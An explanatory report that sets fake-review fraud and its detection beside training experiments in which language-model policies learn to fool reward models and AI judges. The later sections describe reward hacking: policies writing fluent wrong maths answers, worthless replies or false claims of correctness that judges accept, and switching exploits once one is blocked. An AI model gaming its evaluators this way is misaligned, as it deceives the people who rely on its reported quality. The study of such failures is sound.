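Here *p* is the spammer's mix of five attacks, *q* is the set of weights on the five detectors, and the sum runs over the targeted businesses. In each round, the spammer draws an attack for each target and posts the fakes. The detector ranks all reviews by suspicion and removes the fakes it finds in the top 1%. Attacks that earned more become more likely in the next round, and the detector's weights shift to rank the most damaging missed fakes higher. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own mix.

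After 50 rounds, the researchers tested the final combined detector on new accounts. In the Chicago and New York data, it limited the attack's effect on revenue more than any single detector did. In the third dataset, Fraudar used alone did better, because the test accounts had written many reviews and formed the dense groups it is designed to detect. Combining several detectors protects against a change of attack, but performs somewhat worse than a single detector that happens to suit the attack.

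The detector also adds work for the people who check flagged reviews. Its training assigns no penalty to false positives, on the assumption that human inspectors will clear every honest review. In the New York data, flagging the top 1% means flagging more than 3,000 reviews, but the attack adds only 1,800. Even if the detector found every fake, at least 40% of the flagged reviews would be honest. Inspectors with access to account histories might sort these correctly, but the participants in the experiment by Meng and colleagues could not have, because they had only the text and product details.

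Both sides also adapt only by reweighting a fixed list of options, so neither the spammer's five attacks nor the detector's clues can be added to. In the final test, the spammer picked attacks at random instead of looking for the detector's weakest point.

### What an attacker still has to pay for

Free machine-written text helps some sellers much more than others. Yao and colleagues cite prices of $1 to $10 for a human-written fake review on Yelp, and the average asking price in 20 forum posts was $19.60. On a site where anyone can post without buying, a language model can remove much of this writing cost, but the seller still needs an account that the platform trusts. In a game that Dou and colleagues designed, attacks through elite accounts usually had more than eight times the effect of attacks through new ones. The spammer in the game got the elite accounts for free, but a real spammer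 would have to build, buy or rent them.

Sellers on Amazon save little by having a language model write fake reviews, because most recruited reviewers wrote the text for no payment beyond a refund for the product. The model also can't supply a recorded purchase or a reviewer with no links to other sellers who buy reviews.

These costs can change, as the cost of convincing text did after 2017. Few experiments could show how, because few let both the attacker and the detector adapt over many rounds. Yao and colleagues tried a few countermeasures manually, and the reviews in the other two human experiments stayed fixed. A more demanding test would let the attacker search for new tactics after every detector update, charge the attacker for each account and purchase, and count the honest reviews removed by mistake.

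## Case records and platform reports of the arms race

Unlike the attackers in the experiments, real sellers are not limited to tactics that researchers thought of. Regulators, undercover buyers and the platforms have recorded some of what sellers tried. These records are better evidence of the order in which tactics appeared than of how well each worked.

### From free products to paid posters

Until October 2016, Amazon let sellers give people a free or discounted product in return for a review, as long as the reviewer disclosed the deal. It then banned most of these deals but exempted its own Vine programme. By 2019, He and colleagues were watching sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups and refund them through PayPal.

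The refunds seem to be a response to the ban, because they hide the payment from Amazon. Under the earlier disclosed deals, payment was not supposed to depend on the rating, but the Facebook sellers paid only for five-star reviews. The ban may therefore have pushed some sellers from disclosed, mildly biased reviews to hidden, more biased ones. The dates alone don't prove this. The Facebook data start three years after the ban, so they don't show how quickly sellers switched or how many were already paying secret refunds before the ban.

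On sites where anyone can post a review without buying, sellers don't need to give away products to get fake reviews. They can buy the reviews from brokers, and by 2021 some brokers let them choose the star rating and posting speed. The latest such scheme, which a Singapore regulator exposed in September 2026, combines a broker, text written by a language model and posters recruited on the messaging service Telegram.

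### Buying reviews undercover

Which? (2021) bought 20 five-star Google reviews from a broker for a business it had invented. It asked for three to five reviews a day and supplied the exact wording, including praise for an imaginary owner called Catherine. The reviews appeared over the following week under various Google accounts, and one was then deleted. The broker's account manager said that "review filtering" sometimes happens, and that the firm responds by posting more slowly so that reviews stay up.

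The broker loses one review to a deletion, but the deletion also suggests that the pace was too fast or that something else about the posting looked wrong.

The business had no customers, so every review in the test was known to be fake, unlike in platform statistics. Only one of the 20 was deleted. Twenty reviews from a single broker are a small sample, though. If each had the same independent chance of deletion, one deletion in 20 would be consistent with a true deletion rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. But the reviews weren't really independent, because the broker posted them all at a pace it chose to avoid attention.

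In a later investigation, Which? searched Google and found dozens of sites selling manipulated Google reviews. One broker, Xealme, added 19 reviews within a week to the page of "Gold Lion Labs", the business used in the test. Four of the reviewers had also reviewed the same tennis racket shop in Surrey, the kind of overlap that the network classifier of He and colleagues relies on. Some of the suspicious reviewer profiles that Which? reported to Facebook carried on reviewing, and several added reviews to a page advertising bulldog puppies.

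Tests like these can show that a filter misses obvious fakes, but not how common fakes are. They also can't measure how many honest reviews the platform deletes by mistake, because the buyer doesn't post any.

### The Singapore case

The Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore (CCS, formerly CCCS) had dealt with simpler schemes before. CCCS's *Loft Home Furnishing Caught Posting Fake Customer Reviews* describes fake reviews on a retailer's own website. The retailer had to invite past customers to report any fake reviews about their purchases.

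CCCS's *Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* (2025) describes a car-care business that used ChatGPT to write fake five-star reviews and posted them on a third-party site for two years. The investigation began because a customer found a review under her name that she hadn't written. CCCS then confirmed with seven other customers that they hadn't written the reviews under their names either. It could solve the case without recognizing AI writing because the people named in the reviews knew whether they had posted them.

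On 30 September 2026 the commission announced its largest fake-review investigation so far by number of businesses. According to The Business Times' *45 businesses, fake review provider taken to task over fabricated online reviews* (2026), the company Reputifly ran two websites, BuyReviewSG and GetReviewSG, that had served about 100 businesses since at least 2023. Clients bought packages of reviews, which appeared periodically on sites including Google, Facebook, Tripadvisor, Carousell, Yelp and Trustpilot. Reputifly admitted generating the text, recruiting and paying the reviewers, and taking steps to make the reviews look authentic.

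AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) adds that clients had a dashboard for managing their ratings, and that the generated reviews contained deliberate imperfections. In the experiment by Akesson and colleagues, clumsy fakes misled shoppers almost as well as careful ones, so the imperfections probably made the reviews only slightly less persuasive. They also undermine some of the advice in the CMA's March 2026 press release, *Fake and misleading reviews*, which tells consumers to be wary of reviews that seem "a bit too slick" and to trust their instincts.

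The paid posters supplied accounts that belong to real people, which a language model can't supply. This labour seems to be cheap. *Inside Singapore’s fake review trade* (Rahman, 2026) reports listings at S$1 to S$2 per review. CNA's *Sold for S$5 per post* (2026) identified six businesses, including a law firm, a funeral home and a private investigator, that had commissioned fake reviews through two suppliers.

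The websites also had a rating calculator. Presumably it told clients how many reviews to buy, which is simple to work out. A business with *n* reviews and an average of *a* stars reaches a target of *T* stars after

$$k = \frac{n\,(T-a)}{5-T}$$

extra five-star reviews. With 40 reviews averaging 3.8 stars, it needs 20 to reach 4.2, 56 to reach 4.5 and 200 to reach 4.8. At S$5 each, those would cost S$100, S$280 and S$1,000. A business with ten times as many honest reviews would need ten times as many fakes, so small businesses are the easiest to promote this way.

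Forty-five of the 47 client businesses in the first phase of the investigation admitted buying fake reviews. They agreed to stop, remove the fakes and display an apology online and at their premises for six months. The provider agreed to close the service, publish its own apology and give the proceeds to charity. Two businesses declined to give undertakings on the commission's terms, and the commission is still investigating them. A second phase covers the remaining clients and other businesses that may have bought reviews elsewhere.

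Admissions from both buyer and seller are about the best evidence available that particular reviews were fake. They are weaker evidence about the market as a whole, because regulators find the schemes that customers, competitors or public websites reveal, while a careful broker with five clients might never appear in the records.

Platforms do not always delete a fake review when the business behind it reports it. One client, Harmony Funeral Care, said that four of its fake reviews were still visible on 30 September although it had reported them to the platforms, according to AsiaOne's *Businesses apologise after consumer watchdog uncovers fake review operation* (2026). The company had also replied publicly to the reviews, saying that they did not reflect genuine experiences.

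### A replacement guarantee capped at 30%

The provider promised to replace reviews that a platform removed, up to 30% of the number bought. That limit might reflect the removal rate that an experienced seller expected.

Suppose a client buys 100 reviews. Under the cap, the provider posts at most 130. If platforms remove a share *r* of everything posted, the client keeps 100 only if 130 × (1 − *r*) is at least 100, so *r* can be no higher than about 23%. A provider that set the cap so that clients would get their full orders would probably have expected a removal rate below 23%.

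But the guarantee is profitable at any removal rate. Suppose the client pays S$10 per review and each posting costs the provider S$5 (both figures are invented). The provider earns S$1,000 for 100 reviews and spends at most S$650, on 130 postings. If platforms remove 10% of postings, the provider needs about 111 postings to deliver all 100 reviews and makes a profit of about S$445. If platforms remove 60%, the client is left with 52 reviews, and the provider still makes S$350. The cap limits what the provider can spend on replacements, so the provider could have picked 30% without knowing the true removal rate, or because the number sounded generous.

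The six named platforms also have different filters, so a single cap could not match the removal rate on each. The service lasted about three years and reached about 100 clients, which is better evidence that removals were tolerable, because clients could presumably see on their dashboards whether their ratings were going up.

The regulator may be able to measure how often platforms miss fake reviews, for which the guarantee is only indirect evidence. If the provider kept a list of every review it sold, the regulator could check which ones each platform had deleted and how long that took. This would give a miss rate for known fakes on several platforms, from a far larger sample than the 20 reviews Which? bought.

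### Fake criticism with a ransom

Attackers who aren't competitors have also found a way to make money from one-star reviews. Chen (2026), in *Gain City flooded with negative 1-star Google reviews over 2 weeks*, reports that a Singapore electrical retailer received a flurry of one-star reviews. People contacted its staff on showroom numbers listed in its Google profiles and offered to remove the reviews for payment.

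Sabotage made little sense for the Amazon sellers in the Facebook groups, who would have had to buy the rival's product and share the benefit with other competitors. An extortionist on Google Maps, however, can post reviews without buying anything and collects the money directly from the victim. The extortionist can profit even if customers ignore the reviews, as long as the business fears that the reviews will drive customers away.

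Google has responded partly by using its Gemini models to detect these scams faster and by pausing new reviews on profiles under attack, according to Janosi in *Google Review Crackdown Puts Agencies on Compliance Watch*. Pausing works even when the filter cannot tell which reviews are fake, but it also blocks honest customers. A pause of a few days does little harm to a business with a good rating but more to a new one that is still collecting its first reviews, and someone could trigger a pause on purpose to keep a new business from getting them.

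### What removal counts leave out

Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, up from 4.5 million in 2024, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). The removed reviews made up 11% of the 70 million submitted. Trustpilot presents the 7.8 million as "integrity at scale" in its results for investors, reproduced in DirectorsTalk's *Trustpilot delivers strong FY25 growth with expanding margins and AI momentum*. A sceptical investor could equally see the number as a sign of a growing fraud problem on the site.

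The count is not enough to settle this, because very different situations can produce the same number. In both of the invented cases below, people submit 70 million reviews and the platform removes 7.8 million.

| | Good filter, few fakes | Weak filter, many fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes submitted | 8 million | 20 million |
| Share of fakes removed | 95% | 30% |
| Fakes removed | 7.6 million | 6 million |
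| Honest reviews removed | 0.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Total removed | 7.8 million | 7.8 million |
| Fakes among published reviews | 0.6% | 23% |

The platform could issue the same press release in both cases, even though in the second case almost a quarter of the reviews that readers see are fake and the platform has deleted nine times as many honest reviews.

The trend in removals is just as ambiguous. People posted 61 million reviews on Trustpilot in 2024, according to SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report*, so removals rose from about 7% of reviews to 11%. If the filter caught 80% of fakes throughout and spared all honest reviews, the share of fakes among submissions rose from 9% to 14%. If fakes made up 15% of submissions throughout, the filter went from catching about half of them to about three quarters. A stricter filter that deleted more honest reviews would also raise the count.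 Trustpilot says that bad actors are using AI to scale up their tactics, which fits a rising share of fakes, but its detection systems have also changed.

DIGIT reports that Trustpilot removed nearly 2.2 million of more than 39 million reviews in 2020, or 5.7%. This earlier figure doesn't help much because it covers "fake or harmful" reviews, not only fake ones.

Trustpilot's automatic removals rose by 53% in 2024, according to TechInformed, but its total removals rose by only about 36%, from 3.3 million to 4.5 million. The rest of the increase in automatic removals came from software taking over work that people had done the year before.

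The share of removals made by software may be the most misleading number. NewsIreland.EU writes that Trustpilot's automated systems caught more than 90% of the fake feedback. This almost certainly means that software made more than 90% of the removals, not that it caught more than 90% of all fakes. A filter that missed nearly every fake could still score 100% on this measure if no human removed anything.

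Reports from users give a partial but skewed check on the software. In 2024 consumers flagged 92,000 Trustpilot reviews and businesses flagged 601,000. Businesses have a reason to flag criticism whether or not it is fake, but hardly any reason to flag fake praise of themselves.

Tripadvisor's breakdown for 2024 is more informative because it separates automatic rejections from reviews that went to a moderator. It still leaves out any fakes among the 87.8% of submissions that software approved, unless a moderator looked at them later. If one in 20 of those approved reviews were fake, they would amount to 4.4% of all submissions.

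Appeals can reveal some of the honest reviews that were removed by mistake. When a platform restores a review on appeal, it in effect admits an error. But most people whose review disappears may never notice, or may not care enough to appeal. If a platform wrongly removed 100,000 honest reviews, 5% of the reviewers appealed and half of them won, its records would show only 2,500 admitted errors. A platform can therefore have few successful appeals and still have a high false-positive rate.

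A platform could estimate how many fake reviews it misses and how many genuine ones it removes by investigating a random sample of published and removed reviews, for example by asking reviewers for proof of a visit. This would be slow and expensive, and some honest customers would have no receipt, but it would be more useful than another year's count of removed reviews.

The regulators' numbers are not always better. The CMA's press release repeats a claim, attributed to a company called Truth Engine, that up to 50% of online reviews are fake. "Up to 50%" is consistent with any lower share, including Trustpilot's 11%.

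### Reviews that vanished from Google

Outsiders can also count deletions. *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study by Reviewflowz, which sells review-management software, and the consultancy Cartelis. They collected every review on 9,048 business profiles each morning from 11 to 24 August 2026. About half the profiles were in the United States and the rest were in 40 European countries, excluding Britain. The researchers drew brands at random from an open map dataset instead of using Reviewflowz's clients. They counted a review as deleted if it was in one complete listing of a profile's reviews and missing from the next.

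Of 25,895 new reviews, 1.95% disappeared within seven days. One-star reviews, reviews by first-time reviewers and reviews on near-perfect profiles were the most likely to disappear. New reviews had the highest risk of deletion, but they accounted for only about 500 of the 3,022 deletions in the main analysis. Even allowing for reviews posted in the study's last week, most deletions were probably of older reviews, because there were over four million of them.

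The main analysis leaves out six brands that had mass removals, four of them American pest-control chains. These brands had less than 2% of the profiles but about a third of all 4,590 deletions. Google evidently makes some of its deletions in purges, so an average is little help in predicting what any one business should expect, and a study in a different two-week period could have found a rather different rate.

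The risk of deletion also depends on a review's age. Reviewflowz found that the daily risk for a positive review peaks at 1.03% on its seventh day, whatever weekday it was posted. Negative reviews have an early peak of 1.39% on day two and another of 1.58% on day seven. After day eight, the risk drops to about a tenth of the day-seven peak. If Google's system worked in a similar way in 2021, a test that tracked its reviews for only about a week could have ended just as the riskiest days began. Brokers could also learn from this pattern that a fake review that survives eight days will probably last.

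The study's 1.95% doesn't measure how many reviews are fake or how many Google blocks. A daily crawl misses any review that Google stops before publication or deletes before the next crawl. RepuGen, another vendor, cites Google figures for 2025 in which 221 million of the 292 million blocked or removed reviews had already been live. The other 71 million would never have appeared in a crawl.

The crawl also can't show who deleted a review or why. Some reviewers delete their own reviews. In Germany, which supplied 904 of the profiles, businesses use legal complaints to get negative reviews removed in large numbers, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Deleting Local Reviews More Than Ever*. Some of the deleted one-star reviews may therefore have been honest complaints, and others may have been attacks like those Gain City suffered.

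Rhein-Zeitung's *Löschen von Online-Bewertungen* (2026) reports that Google has started showing German consumers how many of a business's reviews have been deleted. The feature set off a debate about whether Google was removing too many reviews, or "overblocking", as Pforzheim University's *The vunk Institute on TV, Radio, and in the National Press* calls it. A high number on a restaurant's profile could mean that the restaurant bought fake reviews, that someone else posted fakes to harm it, or that it had critical reviews removed, and a diner would want to treat these cases differently.

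In April 2026 Google told businesses not to have staff ask customers to name them in reviews. The study found that, across 2.7 million reviews, those that named a person disappeared at almost the same rate as others on the same profile (1.01 times), so Google evidently does not delete such reviews wholesale. The researchers could not see how any review had been requested, so they could not rule out that Google acts against the ones staff asked for, if these are rare. The rule may also have changed what businesses do, which a count of deletions would not show.

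### Law and enforcement

In August 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule that bans fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and bans paying for reviews on the condition that they be positive or negative. The rule took effect that October and lets the agency seek civil penalties from businesses that knowingly break it. Trustpilot's chief executive welcomed the rule in Fortune (2024), noted that the FTC had cited the company 27 times, and assured businesses that following Trustpilot's guidelines would keep them compliant.

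In Britain, a ban on fake reviews and undisclosed paid ones took effect in April 2025. It also covers platforms that hide negative reviews or display misleading star ratings. The Competition and Markets Authority can decide without going to court that a company has broken the law, and can fine it up to 10% of its global turnover.

The CMA held off enforcement for the first three months to give businesses time to adjust, so the lack of early cases does not show that they complied. It then checked the websites of more than 100 businesses that publish reviews. The CMA's *Online consumer reviews* reports that 54 businesses might be falling short of its guidance, some because they had no visible policy against fakes. After the CMA wrote to them, 90% made changes. The check measured whether businesses had written rules, which is much easier to verify than whether their reviews are genuine.

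The CMA also obtained promises from Google and Amazon, the two largest platforms in these studies. In January 2025, it announced that Google had agreed to put warnings on the profiles of British businesses that boost their ratings with fake reviews, and to sanction the people who write them. Amazon later agreed to improve its detection and to penalize sellers as well as reviewers, according to the CMA. The study by He and colleagues had found no sign of penalties on sellers, so these would be a change, but the promises are not evidence that Amazon and Google often apply the penalties.

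On 27 March 2026 the CMA opened investigations into five companies. It is examining whether the review firm Feefo and the car marketplace Autotrader kept one-star reviews out of Autotrader's ratings, and whether the food-delivery company Just Eat's system inflated some restaurants' and grocers' star ratings. It is also examining whether the funeral company Dignity asked staff to write positive reviews, and whether Pasta Evangelists offered customers undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews.

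None of these cases involves a broker or generated text. Two of the alleged practices, staff praise and discounts for reviews, are among the oldest, so newer tactics have mostly added to the old ones rather than replaced them. The allegations about Autotrader and Just Eat don't require any fake reviews, because a company that calculates a score can distort it by choosing what to count. When the CMA opened the five cases, it had reached no conclusion on any of them and said it expected to give an update in September 2026.

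## Training experiments against reward models and AI judges

Regulators and outside researchers see only part of what sellers of fake reviews do. In a training experiment, researchers can record every answer a policy writes and the score each one receives, then grade the same answers with a measure not used in training. They can also repeat a run with a single change, such as a larger judge or a blocked exploit. The drawback is that most of the policies in these experiments are far smaller than the models AI companies release.

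### How the gold reward rises and falls

Most later experiments refer to curves from Gao and colleagues. The researchers labeled pairs of answers with a gold reward model, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. In the main experiments, they trained each proxy reward model on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the proxy and tracked both models' scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

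They measured the amount of optimization by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-*n* sampling, the gain in gold reward followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both formulas, *α* reflects how fast the gold reward rises at first, and *β* how much the proxy's errors later reduce it. Gao and colleagues fitted both values separately for each method and reward model size.

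Suppose *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25. With best-of-*n*, the gold reward peaks at *d* = 2, which is 4 nats, or the best of about 147 answers. The gain falls to zero at *d* = 4, which is 16 nats, or the best of about 24 million answers. At these values, best-of-*n* would need an impractical amount of computation before it did any net harm.

Reinforcement learning covers such distances much more easily. Without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grew by about the same amount at each step. In the formula for reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaked, whatever *α* and *β* are. If the gold reward peaked at step 100, it would return to its starting level by about step 270, assuming the formula holds that far.

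Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. They made no such advance prediction for reinforcement learning, but they did check how well the fitted curve extended to larger distances.

Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so the gold reward peaked higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. The size of the policy mattered less, though only two sizes were compared. The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

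At a given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, so the penalty worked like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings. But Liu and colleagues also found, in much newer runs with AI judges, that a KL penalty did not prevent the policy from exploiting the judge.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy directly on human comparisons by making preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that used DPO and two related methods to train policies with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with human-written ones.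 As the researchers allowed more KL divergence, the policies' win rates rose and then fell. With loose limits on KL divergence, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in *d* fitted them about as well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain. The smallest policy overoptimized most, which seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' result for policy size. In DPO, however, the same network serves as both the policy and an implicit reward model, so a smaller policy also means a smaller reward model.

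### How much optimization a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K* nats, the gain in gold reward is at most

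$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the gold reward, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, so the developer learns nothing about any others. About 2*pM* of these answers are relevant to the prompt. The best of *N* draws from a normal distribution is at most about *σ*√(2 log *N*) above the average, so learning about many more answers improves the best one only a little. The limit on *K* arises similarly, since picking the best of *N* answers uses about log *N* nats.

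If *p* is 1%, the useful budget with 10,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2*pM*), is 5.3 nats, and the gain can't exceed 3.3 standard deviations. With a million comparisons, the budget rises to 9.9 nats and the maximum gain to 4.5 standard deviations, so a hundred times more data raises the maximum gain by 37%. Nobody knows *p* for a real dataset, so a developer can't calculate a safe budget from the formula, but can use it to decide how much to increase the budget as the dataset grows. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats of optimization.

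The formula gives the most that any method could gain from the data. It predicts that extra optimization cannot help once a developer exceeds the budget, but not that quality will fall. Whether quality falls depends on what the proxy gets wrong.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the best gold reward it could achieve with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, log *M* explained 99.0%, and *M* itself only 57%. This is strong evidence that returns diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the square root. The square root did fit significantly better for the two larger proxies. Because the researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, some of the gain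 may come from more varied prompts. They only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy and did not train any policies.

### Rising acceptance without rising accuracy

Maths problems offer better ground truth than a gold model, because a program can check the final answer. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on grade-school word problems, with an AI judge as the only source of reward. The judge saw the problem and the solution, but no reference answer, and had to say whether the final answer was correct. The reward rose with the probability the judge gave to "Yes". Every few steps, Wang measured the policy's accuracy on 200 problems it hadn't trained on.

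The table gives averages for some of the 12 judge-policy pairs. The fooled fraction is the rise in the judge's false-positive rate as a share of the largest rise possible, from its starting level to 100%. A judge that accepted 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later would have a fooled fraction of one half.

| Reward from | Policy | Correct answers, start → step 150 | Accepted answers, start → step 150 | Fooled fraction |
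|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 judge, 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 judge, 8B | 0.5B | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 judge, 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 1.5B | 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 0.41 |
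| Answer key | 0.5B | 33% → 32% | – | – |
| Answer key | 1.5B | 61% → 65% | – | – |

No pairing gained more than four percentage points in accuracy at any stage, and several lost a lot. The policies had learned to write fluent wrong solutions. In one problem, the policy correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the answer.

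On a larger test of 500 problems, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points when trained with an answer key, so its failure to improve under the judges was not simply due to a bad training recipe. The 0.5B policy's gain of 2.2 points with the key could be chance, so it might not have improved under any judge in 150 steps. But it collapsed with the weakest judges and not with the key, which suggests that those judges caused the collapse.

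A developer watching the training answers could have missed the problem, because the 0.5B policy's accuracy on them rose from 24% to a peak of 39% under the 3B judge. During training, a policy picks each word partly at random. When Wang made it always pick the most probable word, its accuracy had hardly changed by step 50. The policy was making fewer random slips but had not become better at maths.

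Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar pattern when a single 4-billion-parameter model wrote answers, judged them and learned from its own verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Training the same model on an answer key didn't inflate the share it accepted. Judges that played no part in training also accepted more of its wrong answers. A Gemma judge accepted 76% of them before training and 92% afterwards, while a Llama judge's rate rose from 48% to 57%. The extent of this transfer varies, since in Wang's runs errors that fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge.

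Zhou had made the model answer without showing its reasoning, which kept accuracy low. A policy's pass rate can exceed its accuracy by at most the share of its answers that are wrong. At 20% accuracy, the gap can reach 80 points, and Zhou measured 74. When the model could reason step by step, it started at 84% accuracy, which limited the gap to 16 points, and Zhou measured about 9. A gap as large as 74 points is therefore possible only on tasks that the policy usually gets wrong.

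### Stronger judges

Within each model family in Wang's experiment, the policy fooled the larger judge less often. Across all 12 pairings, the fooled fraction tended to be lower when the judge had been better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training (rank correlation −0.69, 95% range −0.94 to −0.14). Size alone predicts the fooled fraction poorly across families, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

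A strong judge might be hard to fool because of its own skill or because of its lead in skill over the policy. The difference matters to a developer who expects the next policy to surpass the current judge. Wang compared a 0.5B policy under a 3B judge with a 1.5B policy under a 7B judge. The 3B judge had the larger lead, yet its policy wore down half of the judge's remaining resistance about 3.5 times as fast. This suggests that the judge's own skill matters more than its lead, but with only 12 pairings Wang could not formally separate the two explanations. Only one judge in the experiment was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did.

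Even the 7B judge accepted about half of the wrong answers late in training. A stronger judge limited the damage in these runs but did not make the policy better at maths.

### Static tests of judge flaws

Researchers can also test a judge without training a policy, by giving the judge bad answers and counting how many it accepts. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes a search for short sequences of tokens (the pieces of text that language models read and write) that flip a judge's yes-or-no verdict. The search looks for more natural sequences because some earlier attacks produced strings so improbable that a policy would never write them during training.

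Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, gave seven judges 14 kinds of worthless response to 471 maths problems. One response was a single opening brace, another was only the words "Thought process:", and others just said that the answer was correct. The judges could see the reference answer, so they only had to check whether the response gave it.

A developer could not have told which judge to trust from its size or its accuracy on ordinary answers. A judge fine-tuned to check maths accepted the brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the model it was built from, even though it was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%). A newer judge with 35 billion parameters accepted the brace on 85% of problems but almost nothing else. A judge with only half a billion parameters accepted each of the 14 answers on at most 0.4% of problems.

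A static test shows what a judge would accept, but not what a policy will write.

### Which flaw a policy exploits first

Lyu and colleagues combined the two by calculating each exploit's exposure before training. They multiplied by the 256 answers in a training step to express exposure as the expected number of rewards per step.

Suppose a policy writes a false claim of authority in 2% of its answers and an empty explanation in 1%, and the judge accepts 61% of the claims and 90% of the explanations. The claim earns 3.1 rewards per step and the explanation 2.3, so exposure predicts that the policy exploits the claim first. The false-positive rate alone would predict the explanation. Lyu and colleagues ran nearly this experiment twice, with the claim in 2% of the examples used to prepare the policy and the explanation in 1%. The policy exploited the claim first both times, although after this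 preparation it was already writing the claim more than three times as often as the explanation.

The main experiment trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters in 36 runs, and the policy began exploiting the judge in 12 of them. The exploit that took off first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only six and the highest starting frequency in only two. Across the 24 runs with the four main judges, the false-positive rate still separated exploits that took off from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.974 for exposure.

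Exposure also predicted the timing reasonably well. Before an exploit took off, the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for it. An exploit with twice the exposure therefore took off in about half as many steps.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant these exploits. Only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 answers were among the 14 worthless ones, or less than 0.03 per training step, and no exploit in the main runs spread rapidly from an exposure below 1.92. They fine-tuned the policy on a mixture of its own correct answers and worthless ones, varying how often each kind appeared. Because this design made exposure differ from the false-positive rate, the comparison between them is convincing. The experiment doesn't show how often a policy would find these exploits by itself, and three runs without planted exploits had none within 300 steps.

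### Why hard prompts matter

All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On problems it had solved five to seven times, even exploits with high exposure never became common.

The training method helps to explain this. It subtracts the average reward of a group of eight answers and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the group, each accepted answer gets a training signal of

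$$\sqrt{\frac{7\,(1-q)}{8\,q}}$$

An accepted answer gets a signal of 2.5 when it is the only one of the eight that the judge accepts, and about 0.5 when the judge accepts six. On a hard problem, an accepted exploit may be the only "success" in its group, so training reinforces it strongly. The reinforcement is weaker on an easy problem, where the judge also accepts several correct answers.

Across the runs, an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as strong a signal on hard prompts as on easy ones. The two sets of problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. But Zhou's result also suggests that difficulty matters, since the judge's pass rate diverged most from the true rate when the policy was usually wrong. Developers are most likely to rely on AI judges for difficult tasks, where they can't easily check the answers, so testing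 a judge on easy prompts could lead them to underestimate the problem.

### After developers block a flaw

If exposure determines which exploit becomes dominant, removing that exploit should let another replace it. Lyu and colleagues tested this by repeating four runs with a rule that automatically rejected one kind of worthless answer.

In two runs, they blocked the answer with the highest false-positive rate, which had not been the winner, and the winner stayed the same. In the other two, they blocked the winner, and the policy switched to a different exploit. This delayed the start of exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

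The dates alone could not prove what effect Amazon's 2016 ban on most free-product deals had. In these runs, the starting policy, the judge and the random seed stayed the same, so the block probably caused the switch. However, the researchers blocked a winning tactic in only two runs.

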